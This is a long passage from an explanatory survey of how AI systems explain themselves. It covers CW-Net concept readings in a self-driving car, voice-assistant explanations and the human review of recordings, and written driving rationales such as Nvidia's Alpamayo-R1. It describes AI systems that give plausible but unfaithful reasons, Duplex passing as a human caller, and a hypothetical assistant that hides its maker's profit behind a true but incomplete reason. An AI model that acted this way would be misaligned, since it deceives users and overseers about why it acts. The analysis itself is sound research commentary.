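In one place the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason. The dashboard showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", which suggested that parked cars nearby were the cause. The driver took the wheel, moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The value fell, and the car drove off.

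The driver learned something useful from this explanation because he could test it on the spot by moving the car and seeing what happened. But it doesn't support the claim that CW-Net's concepts cause the car's behaviour. For these tests the team used an alternative version, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer and had no influence on the path. The explanation was post-hoc, meaning that the method that produced it played no part in the decision.

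### The traffic cone

Elsewhere on the track, the car consistently stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone and drove the route again, the car stopped in the same place, and the concept rose and fell in almost the same pattern.

Removing the cone proved the driver's theory wrong, but it did not confirm the researchers' claim that the planner had been "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle. Their explanation is that something about the spot resembled training scenes with that label, in which human drivers had stopped. That fits the readings, but nobody identified what the resemblance was. The record of the Tempe crash had a similar gap, since it included the software's labels but not the reasons for them.

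A wrong label can still explain an action. If a driver brakes because she mistakes a shadow for a dog, "I thought I saw a dog" correctly explains why she braked, though there was no dog. Kenny and colleagues make the same distinction and call the explanation faithful even though there was no vehicle. Confirming it would require holding the concept at a low value, rerunning the planner on the same scene, and checking whether the car would still stop. CW-Net's design makes this test easy, but in the track cases the team changed the road instead.

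### The cyclist

In the most important case, the car seemed to be working properly. The driver repeatedly approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe, and each time the car stopped. But the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. As the driver became aware of this, he began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

His caution was justified. The researchers found that the perception stage had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner kept choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and each time a separate backup system braked because a collision was imminent. A log of only the car's movements would have shown a series of successful stops.

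The case also shows that concepts don't explain everything the car does. CW-Net explains the choice of path, but other parts of the car can overrule that choice. Here the car braked every time without any concept causing it, although Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "a given concept triggered it".

The engineers could in principle have found the fault without driving at a cyclist, by checking the planner's list of inputs or investigating the classifier's near-zero score for the cyclist concept on recorded scenes. The score was probably that low because the planner had no information about cyclists, which left the classifier very little to recognise them by. As a tool for finding faults, CW-Net may therefore be more useful to engineers analysing recorded scenes than to drivers on the road.

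### What viewers learned from the readings

Kenny and colleagues ran two online studies because three cases with safety drivers on a test track can't show how well the explanations work for other people. In the first, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched video replays of the three cases. They chose between two possible reasons for what the car had done, predicted what it would do if something were different, and said how confident they were. Then they watched the same videos with the concept readings added and answered again.

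Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved the reasons they gave. A correct new answer, more confidence in a right answer or less confidence in a wrong one counted as an improvement. People whose reasons improved also tended to make better predictions. But everybody saw the videos without the readings first, and no group watched them twice without the readings. The researchers had also chosen cases in which the obvious explanation was wrong and the readings pointed to the right one. The study shows that people can understand the readings when the readings are helpful. It provides little evidence about the many cases in which a concept with poor precision would mislead them.

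For the second study, the team recorded several hours of driving on public roads in Las Vegas. A person drove while CW-Net ran in the background, because the team did not consider the planner safe enough to drive there. They picked six clips in which the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour, such as braking for no apparent reason, and six ordinary ones. Of the 99 people whose answers counted, 51 saw the concept readings and 48, the control group, saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip the screen went blank and participants answered questions about what the car had detected (perception), why it was acting as it was (comprehension) and what it would do if things changed (projection).

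The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A positive number means that the people who saw the concepts did better.

| | Surprising clips | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

Projection matters most to a driver, who has to know what the car will do next. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.61 would give a random person from the concept group about a two in three chance of outscoring a random person from the other group, which is a worthwhile improvement. The same calculation for perception gives about four in five, but the perception questions were about the car's inputs, and the concept readings nearly supplied the answers.

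Kenny and colleagues conclude that the readings did no significant harm in ordinary driving. But people who saw the concepts did worse at saying why the car was behaving normally, by half a standard deviation. With groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time in a single comparison. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers correctly adjusted for making several comparisons, but this doesn't prove that the readings did no harm. Most driving is ordinary, so a small loss of understanding there could outweigh a larger gain in rare surprises.

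No participant in either study had to take over a moving car. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, say that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and warn that a commercial display must not distract them. The research also doesn't establish that CW-Net is better than other explanations, because the researchers compared it with speed and steering data rather than a rival method.

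### Whether the concepts cause the driving

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the scoring layer receives only the values of eight or ten concepts, so anything that influences the choice of path must pass through them. This is an advantage over post-hoc methods and over driving models that generate a sentence about what they are doing, where the stated reason may have played no part in choosing the path. But the guarantee applies to all the values together, and a driver reads them one at a time.

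A concept can have a high value on the dashboard without affecting the planner's choice. A simplified planner might use two concepts to choose between two paths, one that carries on and one that stops. "Approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.9 for both paths, while "slow" is 0.2 for carrying on and 0.8 for stopping. If each path's score is its value for "slow" minus its value for "approaching stopped vehicle", carrying on scores −0.7 and stopping scores −0.1, so the car stops. The dashboard shows "approaching stopped vehicle" at 0.9, and a driver would assume that was the reason. But if an engineer sets that concept to zero for both paths, the scores become 0.2 and 0.8, and the car still stops by the same margin. Only differences between paths affect the choice, but the dashboard shows the concepts for the chosen path alone.

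A concept value can also carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem researchers call leakage. Whether the car is at an intersection, for example, is equally true of all 146 paths. If every concept value described only the scene, every path would get the same score. Some concepts, such as "slow" and "left", can properly vary from path to path. But CW-Net uses no more than ten numbers to match a planner that used a much richer description of each path, so some of that extra detail has probably leaked into small variations in the numbers.

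A driver would be unlikely to notice these variations. According to Kenny and colleagues, the scoring layer uses raw values that have not yet been converted into percentages. On the raw scale, a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. A driver would read both 0.1% and 1% as "no cyclist", but the scoring layer could treat them very differently.

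### Measuring each concept's share

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much a network's behaviour depends on the concepts it reports. The senior author, Julie Shah, was also a senior author of the CW-Net paper, so the group was partly testing its own earlier work. Their method takes similar situations with different labels, such as a car turning left and a car going straight, swaps the value of one concept at a time from one situation to the other, and records how much the output changes. A faithful network's output should depend almost entirely on the concepts that are present rather than those that are absent.

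The researchers applied the test to a simulated aircraft following another and to CarRacing, a simple driving game. They compared CW-Net with CCW-Net, a new network they designed and trained so that absent concepts would contribute as little as possible.

| | Aircraft | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts present at any time | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Share of the effect expected if all concepts mattered equally | 50% | 33% |
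| Share carried by the concepts present, CW-Net | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| Share carried by the concepts present, CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% |

CW-Net did no better than if the effect had been spread evenly over every concept, present or not, even though it identified the right concept at least 90% of the time in both tasks. When it correctly labelled the car as turning left, its steering still depended just as much on its values for "right" and "straight". A person reading the display would have learned what the car was doing, but not which concept values were producing it.

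Rountree and colleagues did not test Motional's planner, and their result may not transfer to it because that planner has more concepts and chooses among fixed paths instead of producing steering values directly. They also had an interest in showing that the new method beats the old one. Even so, their result refutes the general argument that an explanation must be faithful if every decision passes through named concepts. CW-Net's decisions did so in both tasks, yet the names were a poor guide to what mattered.

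CCW-Net scored better for faithfulness than CW-Net, but in CarRacing its mean squared error in imitating the original controller was about 28 times as large. Both versions still got round the track. In the aircraft simulation, the two imitated the original controller about equally well. Nobody has yet shown that a planner for real roads can have concepts as faithful as CCW-Net's and still drive as well as the original.

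Wrong labels also cause problems. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels in the aircraft task, the share carried by the concepts present fell from 97% to 72%, but the accuracy of the concepts barely changed. A company that checked only whether its display named the right concepts would have missed the problem.

### Faults with no name on the list

Someone has to choose the concepts before training, and the faults that worry engineers most are those nobody has thought of. If Pomerleau had fitted CW-Net to his van, he would probably have chosen concepts such as "left bend", "right bend" and "drifting left". The grass would have been a good guide to all of them, so the display would have been accurate for miles. At the bridge, it might have shown "drifting right" as the van swerved. That would have told him that the network had misjudged the van's position, but not that it had been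 steering by the grass.

A saliency map needs no list of concepts and could have highlighted the grass on the first day. Pomerleau would still have had to wonder why that corner of the map was bright and think of a road without grass. Kenny and colleagues suggest that future versions might find their own concepts without labels. Those could include an unexpected one like the grass, but a person would then have to work out what it was and name it.

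## What users asked voice assistants to explain

When a voice assistant does something odd, the people who keep it at home ask why, but rarely ask which part of a neural network produced an answer. They also want to know what the microphone picks up and who listens to it, whether the voice on the phone belongs to a machine, and whether the assistant serves their interests or those of the company that made it. Companies could answer much of this from facts they already have.

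### A light that comes on by itself

Suppose the hall light comes on at ten past eleven at night, in a house with an Alexa speaker in the kitchen, and nobody there remembers asking for it. There are at least five possible causes, and each calls for a different answer:

| Cause | What the records would contain | What the household needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker matched a sound from the television to "Alexa" and the next words to a command | A short recording and a transcript | The time, the speaker and the words transcribed, and how to change the wake word |
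| A routine that someone set up months ago | The routine's name and what triggers it | Which routine it was, and where to edit it |
| Another person, by voice or through the phone app | The speaker or phone that sent the command | That a person sent it, and perhaps who |
| A suggestion feature that acts on the household's habits | The habit and the setting that allows the software to act | Which habit it was, and how to switch the feature off |
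| A brief power cut, after which many smart bulbs come on | No command at all | That the assistant did nothing, and that the bulb has its own setting |

Amazon's suggestion feature is called Hunches, and since 2021 owners have been able to let Alexa act on a hunch without asking first.

None of these answers requires interpreting a network's weights. An engineer might want to know why the wake-word detector responded to the television, but the recording is enough for the household. Answers that involve another person are more awkward. If the assistant reports that a teenage daughter's phone turned on the light, her parents also learn when she came home.

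In May 2018, Amazon explained in detail why an Echo speaker in Portland, Oregon, had recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to the company, the speaker activated at a word that sounded like "Alexa", and the software interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message. Alexa asked aloud who should receive it and matched more of the conversation to a name in the contacts. It then asked for confirmation and interpreted another word as "right". Amazon described four errors, each of which an engineer could check against the log, but the couple received this explanation only after their story had reached the news.

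### "Alexa, why did you do that?"

In September 2019 Amazon announced two voice commands for Alexa. "Alexa, tell me what you heard" makes the device read back its transcription of the last request. "Alexa, why did you do that?" asks for a short explanation of what it just did.

Users had many occasions to ask for an explanation. In one study of Alexa logs, 26% of requests came quickly after another request, a typical sign that the earlier one had failed. Of the rest, 9.6% were accidental or impossible to process. Together, these two groups made up about a third of all requests.

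The "why" feature left people more confused and frustrated than before, according to early results from a three-year project with 33 German households, reported in *User-friendly Explanatory Dialogues* (Alizadeh, Pins and Stevens, 2023). For *Voice Assistants' Accountability through Explanatory Dialogues* (2024), Alizadeh, Tolmie and colleagues followed 19 households for 19 months to see how people dealt with errors. Alexa's explanations were often single replies that took no account of the situation. Users came to rely on other remedies, such as turning the device off, instead of starting a conversation about what had gone wrong.

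A single reply may not be enough to explain why the hall light came on. Suppose Alexa answers that it received a request to turn on the light. That may be enough if the television was on, but if the house was silent, the reply is alarming, and the household will want to know which speaker picked up the request, whether somebody else is in the house and whether it will happen again. The user may also need to ask promptly. Amazon's help page describes the feature as a way to find out why Alexa "just did something", so a person who checks the weather before asking about the light may get an explanation of the weather report.

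A person asked "Why did you turn that on?" can tell from the tone whether to give a reason, apologise or turn it off again, and expects a follow-up question. Alizadeh and colleagues ran role-playing workshops to explore what an assistant would need to do the same. They concluded that an explanation should be an exchange in which the assistant responds to the user's mood and circumstances as well as their words. The 2023 paper added that the explanation should prompt the user to do something that improves this interaction or the next one.

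These were small, exploratory studies from overlapping research teams, and probably with overlapping households, so they don't show how common the problem is. Turning the device off may also be a sensible response when the only harm is a wrong song. People who depend on the assistant lose more by turning it off, and some of them also meet more errors. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed one adult with Down syndrome for nine months. Alexa became part of the person's daily routine and supported some independence, but it handled speech that differed from the norm less well and had trouble keeping a conversation going.

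### What the microphone picks up, and who listens

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the right words, so somebody has to listen to the recordings and type the words. Amazon had told customers that it used their requests to train its software, but not that people listened to them. In 2019 journalists revealed that all three of the best-known assistants worked this way:

| | What journalists reported | How much the company said people reviewed | What changed |
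|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Bloomberg, April) | Staff and contractors in several countries transcribed recordings, as many as 1,000 in a shift | "An extremely small sample" | Users could opt out of human review |
| Google (the Belgian broadcaster VRT, July) | Of more than 1,000 leaked recordings, 153 began without the wake phrase | About 0.2% of recordings | Google paused the review, then limited it to users who agreed |
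| Apple (The Guardian, July) | Contractors regularly overheard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex | Less than 1% of daily Siri requests | Apple suspended the review, apologised, and resumed it with its own staff and users who agreed |

Even if reviewers pick only 0.2% of recordings at random, a household that makes ten requests a day, or 3,650 a year, would have about seven reviewed each year.

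This opacity came from secrecy, and a company can end it by publishing a page of plain facts. Users also find this kind of opacity the easiest to ask about. *Expert-Generated Privacy Q&A Dataset for Conversational AI and User Study Insights* (2025) notes that earlier collections of privacy questions rarely covered voice recordings. Its researchers gathered people's questions, examined how Alexa and Amazon's policies answered them, and wrote better answers with lawyers and conversation designers.

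Users can also look at their own records, though not easily. In *Demystification of Technology*, Pins, Alizadeh and colleagues worked with 35 households over three years and built CheckMyVA, a browser tool that displays the records Amazon and Google hold. Getting the full file from Amazon took several days to several weeks. The file listed the time, the command and the reply, but not which device handled the request, although Amazon's online log did show this. A household puzzled by its hall light would need to know the device, since it is one of the first things to check. The researchers had to leave out Siri because Apple stores recordings under a pseudonym, a protection that also kept users from getting usable records of their own requests.

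Participants were surprised to find activity at night and to learn that companies kept commands for so long. Some realised they were looking at what the rest of the family had done while they were at work. But the records reassured them overall, since most were about timers and music. Few kept using the tool regularly, though several said it would be useful for looking into unexpected or wrong responses.

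### Whether explanations change trust

In *Ignorance is Bliss?*, Seymour and Such (2023) tested how people react when someone explains a voice assistant to them in advance. They analysed the answers of 1,290 British owners of voice assistants. Each owner read about an invented assistant that worked offline, connected only to its maker, or also connected to other companies' services, such as a coffee seller's. Every description covered the assistant's basic steps, and the researchers added information about reliability, privacy and security in every combination, including none. This gave eight explanations for each of the three versions, or 24 descriptions.

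The reliability information was mostly a list of faults, such as that the software sometimes mistakes other speech for the wake phrase or places an order by accident. The privacy information included where the recordings go and what the maker uses them for. Participants then rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, which the researchers scored so that higher numbers meant more concern.

People who read both the reliability and privacy information were 0.84 points more doubtful that the assistant would work as expected than people who read only the privacy information. People who read only the privacy information rated a data breach 0.66 points less likely than people who read only the reliability information. Seymour and Such conclude that explaining reliability made people more concerned about it, while explaining privacy made them less concerned about privacy.

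The figures don't fully support the claim that the privacy information relieved people's concerns. People who read it gave estimates of the likelihood of a breach that did not differ significantly from those of people who read only the basic steps. Their estimates did differ from those of people who read about faults or security risks, but those texts may have alarmed their readers without the privacy text calming anyone. The rise in doubts about reliability is easier to accept, and it doesn't mean the explanations failed, because assistants do make these mistakes.

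None of the explanations significantly affected how much people trusted the manufacturer. The brand of assistant they already owned had more influence. When asked to describe the assistant in their own words, most participants could explain the wake phrase. But nobody mentioned that a fraudulent service might share a name with an honest one, although about a sixth had read about it.

### Whether the caller is a machine

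In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played developers a recording of Duplex, an extension of Google Assistant, calling a hair salon to ask for an appointment. Duplex said "mm-hmm" while the employee checked the diary. In another recording it called a restaurant to ask for a table. The people who answered showed no sign of knowing they were talking to software.

The audience applauded, but many others objected that Google had built a machine to deceive people. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and singled out the "ummm" and "aaah" that made the voice sound human. Google's engineers had described those sounds as a natural way to show that the system was still processing. Within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. At a demonstration for journalists in June, it introduced itself as Google's automated booking service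 and said it would record the call.

Saying that the caller is a program is the easiest explanation for an assistant to provide of all those people wanted, because it takes only one sentence at the start of the call. It also helps people who never chose to use the assistant. For example, a salon employee who knows that the caller is a program can speak more simply, object to the recording or hang up.

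Even that sentence can be inaccurate. In 2019 Google told the New York Times that a person started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest, so software handled about 64% of calls alone. A restaurant might think it was talking to a machine when a call-centre worker was on the line. In 2025 Google began offering similar calls to American users of its search engine, using its Gemini model, and said each call would begin by announcing that it came from an automated system.

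People often talk about voice assistants as if they were people. In Seymour and Such's survey, participants usually wrote "the assistant", "it" or "she", and seldom called it a machine or a computer. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that companies encourage this through human-like design, and that it leads people to trust assistants in a way that only makes sense between people. On their account, trusting someone means depending on a commitment and risking betrayal. An assistant can't make commitments, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a hearing aid, but can't properly trust it. Any loyalty owed to the user would have to come from the company.

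### Whose interests the assistant serves

A search engine shows a page of results, but an assistant usually reads out one. Gruber, Hargittai and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Awareness as an Important Internet Skill*, point out that this makes users more dependent on the software's choice. In 2019 they interviewed 83 people in five countries, and many seemed to know that an automatic process selected the answer. They had often learned this from other services, such as Google Search or Facebook. People who used assistants regularly didn't necessarily understand them better than people who never used them.

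Suppose someone asks an assistant to order batteries. One pack costs £6 and an equally good one costs £8, but the assistant's maker earns more from the £8 pack. The assistant orders that one and, when asked why, says it has excellent reviews. That may be true and may even have influenced the choice, but it leaves out the maker's higher earnings, the reason the customer would care about most.

Koessler (2024), in *Fiduciary requirements for virtual assistants*, proposes to deal with such conflicts through fiduciary law. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a trustee, who has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Koessler's argument has four steps:

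1. An assistant does the work of recognised fiduciaries. It carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as an agent does, and increasingly gives advice.
2. Users give the company behind it more and more discretion over their money, health and other interests, so the company can harm them by serving itself or by doing the work badly.
3. Users can't protect themselves well enough by giving exact instructions or checking the results, and competition between companies doesn't protect them well enough either.
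4. The law should therefore treat the company as a fiduciary and require it to align the assistant with the user's interests.

Koessler has some evidence of a conflict of interest, since Google acknowledged that its Assistant might, in limited circumstances, rank some providers higher "due to their partnership with Google". There are also precedents in European Union law, which already obliges investment firms and insurance sellers to act in their clients' best interests.

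The best-known objections come from the American law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen, who in 2019 criticised a proposal to make online platforms fiduciaries for their users' data. A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and Khan and Pozen doubted that a company could be loyal to users while it made its money from watching them and selling advertising. Investment firms have shareholders too, and the law still makes them put clients first, so duties to shareholders don't by themselves rule out a duty to users. But clients normally pay an investment firm for its services, while assistant makers have often sold speakers cheaply in the hope of earning money later. Amazon's devices business, which includes Alexa, lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. A strict duty of loyalty would limit how companies could recover such losses,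 and users might have to pay more for the assistant.

A household also contains several people, and fulfilling a duty to one may harm another. The account holder might want a list of everything the smart speaker recorded during the day, and a partner or lodger might not want the account holder to have it.

It would also be hard to prove that the company was disloyal over the batteries, because someone would have to find out whether its profit affected the choice. An investigator could submit the same request many times, changing only the profit on each pack. If the assistant then chose a different pack, profit was a cause. Only the company or somebody with access to its systems could run that test, so a duty of loyalty would have to come with a duty to open the system to inspectors. A plain disclosure, such as "we earn more on this one", would be cheaper and would at least prompt customers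 to compare prices. The issue became more pressing in 2025, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he saw a role for advertising in Alexa+.

### Assistants built on language models

A voice assistant that uses a language model adds a sixth possible reason for the hall light turning on. Someone might ask Alexa+ for a recipe and then complain to a friend that the hall is too dark, and the model might treat the remark as a request.

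Assistants now show users more in some ways. Users can read back their conversations with Alexa+ in its app. Gemini names the connected service it used for a task, and in some modes it displays a summary of the model's reasoning. Users can also ask as many follow-up questions as they like, the kind of exchange Alizadeh and colleagues wanted. But a model can produce a fluent answer even without access to the records that would settle the question. For example, if a timer switched on a light and the software doesn't give the model the list of routines, the model may wrongly say the light came on because of a misunderstanding.

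In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that had let owners of certain Echo speakers in the United States keep their voice recordings on the device. Amazon said its new generative features needed its servers' processing power. Google is more open about human review than it was before 2019. It has told Gemini users that reviewers see some conversations, and has advised them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to read.

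### The stakes compared with driving

A car that fails to brake can kill a stranger, while an assistant that turns on a light at the wrong time does no harm, and the user can easily switch it off. But the same error could also open a garage door if the owner has connected one, and people ask assistants for advice on serious matters. Medical self-diagnosis was one of the three situations in which Mahmood (2025) studied people talking to an assistant powered by a language model. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis describe an American couple who sued Google after its Maps app directed them through a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers robbed and seriously injured them.

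People's need for an explanation depends on how often a system fails as well as how severely. If a voice assistant fails on a third of requests, a household that makes ten a day sees about three failures daily and soon learns, without any explanation, which phrases work. Driverless cars crash too rarely for anyone to learn about them this way, so people who want to know how they fail need records and tests.

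Recordings are an exception among assistants' mistakes because users can't learn by trial and error from a mistake they don't notice. A household may never know that a speaker has recorded a private conversation, and once a reviewer has heard it, the loss of privacy can't be undone. After the crash in Tempe, federal investigators obtained Uber's logs and published what they found. By contrast, the public learned who was listening to recordings from Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri because some of the paid reviewers told journalists.

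## Reasons a system gives in its own words

Most people who ask why a car slowed down would rather have a sentence than a saliency map or a row of percentages like CW-Net's. A car with a language model can supply one, such as "Slowing for the pedestrian at the crossing". This explanation is plausible if someone is at the crossing, since drivers slow down for pedestrians, but it is faithful only if the pedestrian caused the software to choose a slower path.

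Suppose a self-driving car slows at a crossing and gives a pedestrian as the reason, but a traffic light just beyond the crossing has also turned red. If the software slowed for the light and would have done the same with nobody there, the explanation is plausible but false. A passenger who looks out of the window will see the pedestrian and believe it. The passenger may then expect the car to slow the next time somebody crosses while the light is green, when it might not.

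### The frog's reasons

Upol Ehsan, who studies how people interact with AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took a test ride in an Uber self-driving car. A screen highlighted hazards in orange and red to reassure the passengers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), the display looked so alien that he began to wonder whether a car could explain itself as a person would. He and his colleagues tested the idea on Frogger, a 1980s video game in which the player moves a frog across a busy road and a river full of floating logs.

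*Rationalization* (2017) treated explanation as a kind of translation. A network of the type used to translate languages turned the state of the game and the frog's latest move into a reason in English. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues trained such a network on the words of 60 people who played the game and explained each move aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after every move so that they could talk, and this produced more than 2,000 examples.

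Another 128 people watched videos of five moves. Each move came with the network's reason, a reason picked at random from the players' recordings, and the player's reason that the researchers considered best. Viewers rated whether each reason sounded human, justified the move, helped them understand it and gave them confidence in the frog. The network's reasons scored higher than the random ones on all four ratings, but lower than the best human ones.

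In a second study, 65 people compared reasons from two versions of the network, one that received only the squares near the frog and one that received the whole board. The whole-board reasons gave more people confidence in the frog, by 48 to 15. But the researchers had already found that a program could learn to play well from the nearby squares alone. People could therefore prefer a reason that mentioned a distant log even when the program playing the game had no information about that log.

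Neither study could test whether the reasons were true, because human players had made the moves in the videos. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their reasons "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". They argue that people, too, communicate well by giving plausible motives without knowing what their brains did. That defence is fair in a game, but a supervising driver would use the reasons to judge when the software is likely to fail, and reasons learned from human players mostly show him how human players think.

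### How readily people accept a reason

A sentence can persuade people just by having the form of a reason. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues reported asking people at a photocopier to let someone with five pages go first. About 60% agreed when they heard no reason, and 94% agreed when they heard that the person was in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed. With 20 pages, however, the empty reason worked no better than none. People seem to examine a reason more closely when agreeing is more inconvenient, but a passenger in a self-driving car has little information to check the car's reason against.

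Expertise gives little protection against misleading explanations. MIT Technology Review describes a study in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular tools for explaining a model trained on census data. The tools helped some of them find missing values, but many trusted the explanations too much, even after the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. Some invented stories to explain the oddities. The explanations were charts, so the study doesn't show how the same people would have treated written sentences, which are easier to read and perhaps easier to believe.

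### Reasons written by onlookers

Jinkyu Kim and John Canny, who had tested attention maps by covering patches of the picture, later worked with others on a driving network that generates written explanations of its actions. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) asked people to watch 77 hours of dashcam video as if they were driving instructors and write down what the driver did and why. The resulting public dataset, BDD-X, contains explanations for more than 26,000 actions.

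One network, the controller, learned to predict the driver's acceleration and changes of direction from the video. A second network learned to write sentences such as "The car slows down because the light is red". The researchers distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from rationalisations, which only justify what the controller did.

To get introspective explanations, they tied the second network's attention to the controller's. In the strict version, the two shared one attention map. In the looser version, the second network had its own map but paid a penalty during training whenever it differed from the controller's:

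penalty = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the controller's attention weight on region i of the picture, and bᵢ is the second network's. Suppose the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on the red light and 0.2 on the pedestrian. The penalty is zero if the second network has the same weights and 0.83 if it has them reversed, in which case training shifts its attention towards the light. The network that wrote rationalisations was trained without this penalty, so its attention could fall on any region.

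Three judges rated the reasons for 250 clips, and a reason counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it. The looser introspective version scored 66.0%, the rationalisations 64.0% and the strict introspective version 62.4%, so the best and worst differed by only nine clips. The judges were in effect rating plausibility, and a network not tied to the controller did about as well on that measure as one that was.

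Tying the explanations to the controller improves them, but only to a limited extent. In one clip the controller attended to the car in front, and the introspective networks gave that car's slow speed as the reason, while the rationalisation was that the car was turning right. But attention marks only the regions that could have influenced the controller, and Kim and colleagues left the patch-covering check for later work. They also finished training the controller before training the second network, so the sentences did not influence the driving.

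The people who wrote the training sentences were not the drivers, so they had to guess at the drivers' reasons. They could guess that a driver stopped for a red light, but not that she had been looking for a parking space. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) classifies natural-language explanations as "intrinsic" rather than post-hoc. That label is too generous for a system that learned to explain itself from such guesses.

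### Wayve's talking models

Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software, had its drivers talk through their decisions as they drove. In September 2023 it announced LINGO-1, a model trained partly on their commentary. LINGO-1 could describe a scene and answer questions about it, and Wayve put its accuracy at about 60% of human performance. LINGO-1 did not drive the car, so its explanation of why the car had slowed was outside commentary on the decision.

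LINGO-2, which Wayve announced in April 2024 and tested on public roads, produced both the commentary and the path. It could also follow written instructions such as "pull over", which showed that language input could change where the car went. This didn't establish that the model's own commentary had played any part in its decisions, and Wayve acknowledged that it still had to measure how well the explanations matched the driving.

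### Rewarding a car for matching its words

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes its reason before it produces a path. It is a vision-language-action model, so it takes in camera images and outputs both text and movement. The text is a short "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because of a pedestrian. A separate path decoder then generates about six seconds of driving. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason.

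Nvidia prepared 700,000 video segments with written reasons for the driving decisions in them. People wrote some of the reasons, and language models such as GPT-5 wrote most. To prevent hindsight, the reasons could cite only causes from the two seconds before the decision. But these reasons again come from onlookers, and a network that learns to imitate both the reasons and the driving may generate a reason that contradicts its planned path.

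Nvidia therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score has three parts:

1. Another AI model grades the reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference reason for that scene.
2. A program converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with what the sentence says the car will do. The model gets 1 if they match in both speed and steering. It gets 0 if they don't, or if the program can't interpret the sentence.
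3. The path earns a better score for staying close to a human driver's, avoiding collisions and moving smoothly.

Nvidia measured the effect of each part on a small version of the model:

| Rewards used | Grade for the reason (0 to 5) | Agreement of reason and path (0 to 1) | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
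| Reason and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reason, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row shows that judging a system by how good its reasons sound can be misleading. When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the reasons, their grade rose by almost half, but they matched the car's path less often than before. Adding the second reward raised agreement well above its original level.

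But a stated reason can agree with the car's path without being faithful to what caused it. If the model writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and the path slows down, it gets the full point for agreement even if the red light was the cause. The grade for the reason can also miss the error, because it compares the sentence with a labeller's, and the labeller may also have noticed the pedestrian first. Nvidia used the same kind of agreement check to train the model and to measure its progress, so the 0.85 is less impressive than the same score on an independent test would be.

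Learning to write reasons seemed to improve the driving. In difficult scenes the path error was about 12% lower than for a model trained to produce only paths, and the car left the road in 11% of 75 simulated scenarios instead of 17%. These results are a good argument for training on reasons, but they don't show that any particular sentence is true. The path decoder can detect the red light without the sentence because, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, it also uses the model's internal calculations about the pictures and the car's recent movement.

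### Changing the sentence and removing the object

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), an outside group at the South Korean university KAIST, tested how much a driving model's written reason affects the path it produces. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, they let each model write its reason, changed the text, and had the model produce a path from the changed text and the same pictures. For example, they replaced "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the way ahead was clear. Because any change of wording might slightly alter a model's output, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

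The table gives results for three models on the same 349 recorded events. The distances are averages over the whole path. The last column covers only scenes where the model's own, unedited reason had the car going left or right, and shows how often the path ended on that side.

| Model | Shift when the meaning changed | Shift when the reason was deleted | Shift when the cameras went blank | Stated side matched the path |
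|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.04 to 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
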